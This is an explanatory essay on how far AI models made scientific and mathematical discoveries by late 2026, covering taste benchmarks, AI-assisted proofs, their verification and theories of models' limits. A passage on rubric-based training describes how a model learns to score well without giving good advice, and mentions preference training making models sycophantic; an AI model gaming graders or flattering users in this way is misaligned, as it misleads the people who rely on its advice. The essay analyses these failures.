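The problems also came with a quick and reliable score after each experiment, which researchers often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation scores for four of the problems. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drops were not statistically significant. The experts had not attempted this harder version, so we can't tell whether people would have coped better.

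The successful attempts relied on existing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final solutions, and none contained a major component that was absent from earlier research. The experts' solutions didn't either, so this reflects the kind of work the problems called for more than a difference between models and people. The test therefore measured skill in improving known methods and had little chance to reward a more original idea.

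### Can models choose the problem as well?

*TasteVal* gave everyone the same problems, so it could not test whether a model would have picked good ones. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. It gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and compared the proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models reached about 26 per cent of the human level in matching the papers that researchers cited, and 18 per cent in matching their ideas.

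A low match could mean that the models found good ideas that people had overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals and published papers without knowing which was which. The proposals' ratings were closest to the papers' on presentation and furthest below them on expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper received the worst ratings, so they were probably weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. As in the earlier comparison with published ideas, the papers had an advantage because researchers had already filtered out weaker projects.

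Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into specific approaches. That seems to conflict with *TasteVal*, where Opus 5.5 was better than experts at choosing what to try. Feedback likely explains the difference. In *TasteVal*, a model could try something, see the score and change course many times, whereas a proposal has to be good before anyone has run an experiment.

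## How much have models discovered so far?

Dwarkesh Patel asked in 2025 why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had never used it to make a discovery. By December 2026, a model had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, and models had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. However, people posed most of the problems that models solved, and there is much less evidence that models can find problems worth solving than that they can solve them.

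### How did 2026 change Patel's question?

Many people were making the same complaint as Patel in 2025, according to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

In January 2026, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, told an interviewer "I don't think models are there yet", referring to game-changing discoveries. He thought models were already useful for finding forgotten solutions and connecting distant fields. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026) presented his remark as an admission that models could not discover anything new, but a commenter corrected this by quoting more of the interview.

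In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six months later.

The broad version of Patel's complaint therefore no longer holds. But he meant connections that a model would notice without being asked, and the discoveries of 2026 mostly began with someone giving a model a stated problem.

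### Which mathematical problems have models solved?

The geometry problem from May is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a flat sheet. For example, a three-by-three grid of points with spacing 1 has 12 such pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured about 80 years ago that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than the conjecture allows.

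METR notes that in April 2026, shortly before the model solved this problem, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, listed it among the ten most important. OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the result and published their reactions, which the blog post *an openai model solved famous math* (2026) quotes. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the result a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

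The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). It bends shapes but leaves their areas unchanged, and the polynomial map that turns (x, y) into (x, y − x²) undoes it. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map scales every small region by the same non-zero factor, another polynomial map can always undo it.

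Stephen Smale included the conjecture in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude Fable and found a counterexample in three and more dimensions. In principle, a counterexample is much easier to check than a long proof. A reader can calculate the magnification factor and confirm that the map sends two different inputs to the same output, so no second map could undo it.

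OpenAI's next major result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Clay's rules allow such a force.

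According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 AI agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem. OpenAI then ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that this used $6 million to $10 million worth of computing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding ten other results much lower, at about $2,000, based on the price of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

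On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers. A standard formula estimates that there are about 178 primes below 1,000, while the actual number is 168. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of such errors to the points where a certain function equals zero. If those points lie where he thought they did, the estimate is never wrong by much.

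Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and did much of the mathematics, including key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

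Few people expected the result so soon. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

### How far have people checked the proofs?

Most of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. But Lean can't check whether the statement being proved matches the problem mathematicians care about, so a person has to compare the two.

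People outside Anthropic checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the standard statement, and that separate programs then checked the proof, which is about 17 million lines long. The organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof.

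The Navier–Stokes proof exists as a 166-page paper and as Lean code, which ran without errors. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the paper and the code don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted before the institute considers it.

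On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's claim that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof.

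A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), an incorrect plus or minus sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Few people had read the 722 papers by then, so the small share withdrawn is a poor guide to how many are wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors that may be serious.

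Successes alone can't show how reliable the model is. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). If each family of results answers one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would also show which kinds of mathematics are hard for it.

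| Claim | Announced | What people had checked by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | Lean proof runs, but differs from the paper; Clay has not accepted it |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October | About 42% of main results in Lean; three papers withdrawn |
| Kakeya conjecture, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis on how fast programs can solve certain problems | 26 October | OpenAI released the model's work for experts to study |
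| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | 26 October | OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | 20 November | Authors had not released a data file needed for a key step |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Outside groups certified the Lean statement and proof; Clay undecided on the prize |

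The stronger Navier–Stokes result in the table came from Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The Hindustan Times article *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported in late November that nobody could fully check the result until Alpöge and Buckmaster released the missing data.

### Who deserves the credit?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had also spent almost a year on related fluid problems before OpenAI began, using Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August, as Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. They put their drafts into Codex. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems and set its model to work on all six open ones.

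Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those drafts and said he got no answer. OpenAI replied publicly that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work. At first it also said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, including through training. Buckmaster told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more than it admitted. OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders can't test it for traces of the drafts.

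The dispute affects what we can conclude about the model from the proof. If the drafts influenced the model, some of the ideas came from Buckmaster and Alpöge. If they did not, the agents found their own method, but for a problem that specialists already thought was close to being solved. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was wrong, because the pair had worked on the Euler equations, a related description of fluids. OpenAI acknowledges that their result came first.

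On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still checking it in November. If it is correct, a person solved the problem without AI at about the same time, so solving it would not show that a model can do what the best humans can't.

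### How valuable is a proof that nobody has read?

Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and many published results relied on it. With a proof, those results no longer depend on an unproven assumption, but mathematicians also hoped a proof would bring new ideas. Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Until people understand Alpöge's proof, they can't say which it contains, or whether its methods are useful elsewhere.

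People struggled to learn much from the Navier–Stokes paper too. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Two weeks after its release, he told NPR that it "doesn't teach us much", but he thought a thorough rewrite could help the field.

Opinions of the October manuscripts varied more. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Michael Douglas of Harvard said their release began a new era in mathematics.

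Poor writing is a smaller fault than a lack of ideas, and people or later models may be able to fix it. But for now the models have produced results faster than anyone can understand them, so mathematicians have learned less than the number of theorems suggests.

### Has the overall rate of discovery increased?

A few famous results don't show whether a whole field is moving faster. METR looked for changes in long-running records of discoveries, taking January 2026 as when AI's effects might begin to appear. It found a sharp acceleration in reports of software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in optimisation (making known methods faster or more efficient).

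The right-hand column below scales each 2026 count up to a full year.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts it | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

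Most of the extra reports for cURL and OpenSSL credit AI, but only 37 of Firefox's 342 and 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 do. Some people may have used AI without saying so. Others may have searched harder without AI because they feared attackers would use it.

Many of the new flaws also matter little. The cURL project classed 12 of its 15 AI-credited flaws as low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported vulnerabilities grew by 45 per cent over the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by 10 per cent. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the second figure could still catch up.

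In mathematics, METR counted solutions to problems on existing lists, since nobody could have chosen those problems to suit a model. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and people solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. There were three more advances between his update in December 2025 and METR's note in August. GPT-5.4 Pro and Liam Price solved one problem, OpenAI's Astra solved half of a second, and three mathematicians solved another one.

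That is weak evidence of a change. The old rate would produce about 1.2 solutions in eight months on average, and if solutions arrive at random, three or more would appear in about 13 per cent of eight-month periods. METR also found that monthly submissions of combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers doesn't measure their value. The Navier–Stokes proof, the October manuscripts and the Riemann proof all came after METR's note, so the acceleration in mathematics is probably clearer now.

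METR saw no sign of faster progress in optimisation records. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. In a contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, but people had made bigger improvements before. METR calls the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", because other researchers had reported that a simple model improved the best known result on all five problems they tried.

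METR offers four possible explanations for the differences between fields:

1. People may have spent much more on searching for vulnerabilities than on other kinds of discovery.
2. Some problems may be harder for language models, for reasons that the next section examines.
3. AI companies may keep improvements to their own methods secret.
4. The records for some fields may be too poor to show an acceleration.

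METR had AI agents collect and analyse the data and warns that mistakes probably remain. Its records also leave out most of science, because physicists, chemists and biologists usually judge one another's work by its quality, which can't be reduced to a single number. One well-known contribution to biology came from AlphaFold, which is not a language model. Iyer notes in *Does AI speed up research?* that laboratories had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins in the 50 years to 2020. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million. Researchers still have to make and test proteins, but the predictions help them choose which ones.

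### Are models picking the low-hanging fruit?

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR have proposed a model of research progress that compares discoveries to apples on a tree. In Iyer's explanation, an apple's height represents how long a skilled person would need to make the discovery. An AI agent is like a robot that can pick every apple up to a certain height, including some that people have missed, but none above it. In March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms that would take a professional about a week.

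An agent that can make only the discoveries a person could make within a week won't make harder ones by running more times. Suppose a program has 30 possible improvements, and a person would need less than a week to find each of 20 of them and several months to find each of the other ten. The agent might find all 20 within a day, but running it again would find nothing more. A researcher who spent a year on the program might find three of the other ten, which the agent could not.

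This model explains much of what METR found. Agents should do well where few people have looked carefully, such as in neglected computer code or minor Erdős problems, and add little where experts have competed for years, as with chess programs. It also explains how the flat records can coexist with large gains on an Anthropic test. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The code had many easy improvements left, unlike a record that hundreds of people have tried to beat.

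Spending could explain the same pattern, since companies have paid for huge searches for software flaws and nobody has done the same for chess programs. If the pattern depends on how hard the discoveries are, repeated searches of the same code with the same model should soon stop finding flaws, and discoveries should pick up again when a better model arrives. If it depends on spending, discoveries should continue for as long as somebody pays for the searches.

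The Riemann hypothesis is hard to call low-hanging fruit, because mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 167 years. AI must therefore now be able to make mathematical discoveries that would take humans far more than a week of work, at least with Alpöge directing it. The apple model doesn't support Iyer's conclusion that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas, because the limit it places on agents could come from poor judgement, too little computing power or something else. Iyer does acknowledge that AI may make harder discoveries in fields such as mathematics, where people can easily check the answers.

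### Can models carry out a whole research project?

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude agents had carried out an open-ended project in AI safety from start to finish. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers scored each attempt with

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

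The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, recovered 97 per cent. With the invented floor and ceiling above, recovering 23 per cent of the gap would give a score of about 65 per cent, and recovering 97 per cent would give about 79 per cent.

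The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were better per hour. But agents can run in parallel, so it's much easier to add more hours of their work than of people's.

The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' best method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. It may have relied on features of the test set-up, which can happen when someone tries many methods and keeps the highest-scoring one. The project shows that agents can go from a question to a high score with little help, which is a large part of research. It is weaker evidence that they can produce findings that hold elsewhere.

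### Who chooses the problems?

The models worked on questions that Erdős, Smale, Riemann and the Clay institute had already picked out as important. When a problem is famous, other people have spent decades judging what is interesting, what is likely to be true and which approaches have failed. Companies also chose which problems to give their models and which results to announce.

This help is easy to overlook when the prompt is simple. METR quotes several companies that say their systems needed no expert guidance. In an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. But METR points out that people may have used their expertise to choose the problem, train the model or verify the answer.

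The October manuscripts might be an exception. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated those questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this.

If the manuscripts are correct, the next step is to find out whether they address good questions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That share may not be low, since he might find a similar share of interesting papers in an ordinary batch by human number theorists. A fair test would mix the model's manuscripts with human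 papers, hide who wrote them, and separate the questions the model posed from those people gave it.

Posing problems and solving them also overlap, because a mathematician working on a hard problem has to invent easier ones along the way. Claude must have done some of this in the Riemann proof. But the final goal helps the mathematician judge the easier problems, since a good one brings the proof closer. A researcher looking for a new subject has no such guide. Finding a new subject was also the harder task for models in the earlier study that compared their proposals with research people published in 2026.

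Anthropic argues that progress may not depend much on this skill. It says that major new ideas in AI are years apart, and that most progress comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also argues that if people only set directions, they could still direct far more research than before. This is plausible for AI development, which gives quick results and has many obvious next steps. It is less convincing for a field where people don't yet know what to measure, or where one wrong choice of problem can waste years of laboratory work.

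## Why might models do better on problems with checkable answers?

The simplest explanation is that developers can train models much more effectively when a program can check the answers. Most of the evidence fits this. But some researchers think models also lack a kind of reasoning needed to develop new theories, and others think they lack the background thinking people do when nobody has asked them anything. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

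| Explanation | Where models should be weak | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little feedback | Where results are slow, noisy or a matter of opinion | Training on more scored examples |
| A missing kind of reasoning | Where progress needs a new explanation, even one that people can check | A different kind of model |
| A missing activity | Where nobody has asked the question | Computing time for unprompted thinking |

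### How does training on checkable rewards work?

One cycle of reinforcement learning on checkable rewards goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, such as an equation to solve.
2. The model writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
3. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
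4. The program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the positive attempts more probable and those in the negative attempts less probable.

The developer repeats this with a huge number of problems. Nobody has to show the model how to solve them, so it can learn methods that people don't use. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei explains that imitating good examples helps until the model gets some answers right. After that, the model does better by learning from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's.

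If all eight attempts fail, each one's score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The reward also depends only on what the program checks. A correct proof of a dull theorem gets the same reward as a correct proof of an important one, so this training does little to teach a model which theorems are worth proving.

### Why is advice harder to train this way?

Suppose a developer wanted to train a model on what happened to people who took its advice, such as the woman of 58 with an inheritance. The model could write her eight recommendations, but she can follow only one, so the other seven would get no reward. The reward for the one she followed might take years to arrive and would depend heavily on the stock market.

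Luck also makes small improvements in advice hard to detect. Suppose one adviser's recommendations work 55 per cent of the time and another's work 50 per cent of the time. The number of clients each adviser needs for a reliable comparison is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally good advisers to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The answer is about 1,560 clients per adviser.

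| Success rates | Outcomes needed per adviser |
|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
| 52% and 50% | 9,800 |
| 51% and 50% | 39,200 |

Training doesn't require this much certainty about each piece of advice, since it can average over many noisy rewards. But it still needs many outcomes, and each may take months to observe, whereas a proof checker returns a result almost immediately and always returns the same result for the same proof.

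Developers could train models on feedback that arrives sooner, such as whether the client liked the advice. Preference training does this, and it can make models sycophantic.

### Can a rubric replace the outcome?

Developers can also use a rubric as the reward. Another model scores each attempt against the rubric, as in HealthBench, and the total replaces the 1 or 0 in the cycle above. The model being trained then gets feedback within seconds on questions with no single right answer. This feedback is more informative than a simple rating because the rubric gives credit for each thing the answer does well.

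Training with a rubric can teach a model to score well without giving good advice. Suppose the rubric for the inheritance question gives 4 points for comparing the mortgage rate with the likely pension return, 4 for mentioning early-repayment charges, and 6 for asking about other savings. In one attempt, the model asks about her other savings and waits for the reply before recommending anything, which scores 6. In another, it compares the rates, mentions the charges, tells her to put everything into her pension, and only then asks about other savings. This scores 14, even though the question comes too late to affect the advice. The average score is 10, so training makes the second approach more likely and the first less likely.

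A model might also learn to write that its plan "takes full account of your circumstances", and a careless grader might give it credit for saying so. If no grading criterion covers a user's wish to leave money to her son, training doesn't reward the model for asking about it.

Developers can add penalties, deduct points for length or rewrite a rubric's criteria, but only after somebody notices the problem. Rubrics also contain the opinions of the experts who wrote them, so they can help a model learn what experts know how to describe, but they are less useful for teaching it to give better advice than those experts would.

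### Do models lack the reasoning behind new theories?

Better feedback would not be enough for new physics, according to Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases his argument on three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished:

- Deduction applies a rule. Rain wets the street and it rained, so the street is wet.
- Induction finds a rule from examples. The street was wet after every shower, so rain wets the street.
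- Abduction proposes an explanation. The street is wet, so it probably rained.

According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. He thinks they can't invent an explanation that nobody has put into words.

His main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fitted the observations almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by proposing an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so Zahavy concludes that induction could not have produced the theory.

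Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction needs premises. Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might have saved him time. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity was weak. Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake. Zahavy thinks current systems could find such errors by searching combinations of assumptions.

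Zahavy thinks a model could not have come up with the equivalence principle. Einstein imagined a person in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. Objects the person lets go of hit the floor just as they would under gravity, so the person cannot tell the difference from inside the lift. Einstein concluded that the effects of acceleration and gravity are equivalent. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this conclusion by imagining physical sensations, which a model trained on text has never had. As a remedy, he proposes a world model, a simulated environment in which an AI system can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable and seeing what happens.

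Some independent evidence supports the idea that good predictions don't require a grasp of the underlying laws. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes tests in which predictive AI systems formed a realistic picture of the simplest simulated systems, but did this much less well as complexity increased.

### Does inventing a theory require a body?

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) recounts an objection by Yong Zheng-Xin that Einstein's route was not the only one. The physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations from special relativity and quantum field theory, mostly by deduction. But Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to reach, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907. His derivation shows that the theory can be reached without imagining a fall, but not that anyone could have discovered it that way at the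 time.

Michael Farmer's *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that some discoveries consist of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which a suitable diagram or notation can reveal. As Balani and Panda note, the equivalence principle may be such a case, since it treats the mass that resists acceleration as the same quantity as the mass that gravity acts on. Farmer doesn't claim that current models have general scientific creativity.

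Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at high frequencies, which was plainly false. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter and radiation exchange energy only in units of

E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. At high frequencies each unit is large compared with the available heat, so the object gives off little energy there. Planck needed no imagined sensation for this step. But the old theory clashed with measurements, so he had the kind of error signal that Einstein lacked. His case is a good reply to the claim about bodies and a weaker one to the claim about missing data.

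Balani and Panda suggest a different obstacle, which is that nothing forces a model to abandon a failing rule, because a wrong answer takes no more energy to produce than a right one. It is unclear why the penalty for a wrong answer has to be physical. Training on checkable rewards already penalises errors, and a model can detect a contradiction in its own written reasoning. Balani and Panda propose experiments to test their idea but have not run them.

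Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested part of the jump directly. They gave 14 models incomplete mathematical structures to complete, first without special constraints and then with constraints that ruled out the most natural answer. In a simple version, a structure has a start with one item, an end with one item and an unknown middle. The natural answer is that the middle also has one item. The researchers then require an operation that

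- leaves the item linked to the start in place,
- moves at least one other item,
- puts everything back when applied twice.

The middle must have exactly three items, two of which swap places. If it had only two, one would have to stay in place and the other would have nowhere to move. A further constraint rules out more than three.

On the main set of problems, three of the models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 attempts without the constraints, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 attempts with them. Models can therefore move beyond the answer that comes most naturally. However, the researchers supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a leap like Einstein's also involves proposing both.

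In a 2025 test by Sun and Saparov, which Balani and Panda cite, models had to propose the simplest hypothesis that explained some observations about an invented world. They did reasonably well in simple worlds but much worse in complex ones, and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards did not remove the decline. This suggests that feedback alone may not be enough, although newer models might do better.

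Wolf has suggested testing this more directly by taking a discovery made after a model's training and seeing whether the model starts generating the right questions about the subject. The earlier guessing game with new papers is similar to this test, but a guide chose the answers that led the model to the idea.

### Do models favour the most common ideas?

*Mean Articulation Machines* traces the problem to how often ideas appear in the training text. Its argument is that a model favours whatever people have written most often on a subject, so it should do well at tasks that rely on documented knowledge and badly at tasks that require contradicting it. The paper ranks strategic tasks accordingly:

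| Difficulty for models | Examples |
|---|---|
| Easiest | Combining opinions from many sources; applying a standard framework to a company |
| Slightly harder | Borrowing a strategy from another industry; suggesting a customer loyalty scheme |
| Harder | Explaining a puzzling change in demand; predicting how rivals will respond to a price cut |
| Hardest | Deciding under deep uncertainty; planning over many years; proposing an idea that contradicts several accepted beliefs |

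Apple's first iPhone is the paper's example of the last kind. In 2007 the industry expected a good phone to have physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a plastic screen and the fastest available mobile network. Apple rejected all four, and a model trained on what people had written about phones would probably have advised against doing so.

But so would most human experts, and a client who rejected four industry beliefs at once would usually lose money. The example was chosen because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often an adviser should recommend such a gamble.

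Some of the paper's evidence is also old. It cites a 2023 study in which models could decode messages whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, a common trick online, but not by two or eight places, which is equally simple. The paper concludes that models cannot make scientific breakthroughs because of how they work. But OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture in geometry, so models can evidently contradict a respected belief, at least in mathematics. Training on checkable rewards may explain why, since it makes correct answers more likely even if they were rare in the original text. There is no such reward for a company's decision to make a phone without keys.

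### Would models discover more if they kept thinking?

Another explanation is that models normally do nothing between requests. Gwern suggests this in *LLM Daydreaming* as an answer to Patel's question about missing discoveries. People keep thinking while they rest, and may have an idea about something they had not considered for years. A model also doesn't normally learn from its own thoughts, because its parameters stay fixed after training.

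Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, proposes a background process to fill the gap:

1. A program picks two stored facts or concepts at random.
2. A model looks for an unexpected connection between them.
3. A second model rates the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program stores the best results, which can then form part of later pairs.

Searching pairs of facts for insights would be expensive because nearly all pairs are useless, and a store of one million facts contains about 500 billion of them. Gwern guesses, by analogy with the human brain, that background thinking might multiply costs by up to 20, but also suggests that a good system could cost about 100 times as much per task. A task that now costs 10 cents would cost up to $2 by the first estimate and about $10 by the second. Few people would pay that for an occasional insight, so Gwern expects researchers to be the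 main users and developers to use the best results to train cheaper models.

These are rough guesses, and the essay reports no trial of the process. The second model's judgement is probably the greater difficulty. Suppose one pair in a million leads to a valuable idea, and the second model approves every valuable idea but also one in every thousand useless ideas. It would approve about 1,000 useless ideas for each valuable one, and somebody would still have to pick out the valuable one.

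Models already propose connections between separate literatures far more often than published researchers do. This suggests that they have more trouble choosing among connections than coming up with them. Background thinking could still help in another way, because models seldom look for connections unless someone asks.

Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, is also optimistic about building such systems. He argues that people form ideas by recombining what they know, just as models do, and that models may only lack software that prompts them with the right combinations. He doubted that a lack of physical experiments was the main obstacle, because models had made little progress even in mathematics, which needs none. That argument no longer holds after the mathematical results of 2026. But those results don't show that experiments are what models lack in other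 fields, because answers are easiest to check in mathematics, which could also explain the progress there.

### What does forecasting show about open-ended judgement?

Forecasting helps separate these explanations because it requires judgement about messy evidence but eventually produces a clear score. For example, someone estimating the chance that a government will fall by June has to decide which facts matter and how much, but the outcome will be known by June.

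A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

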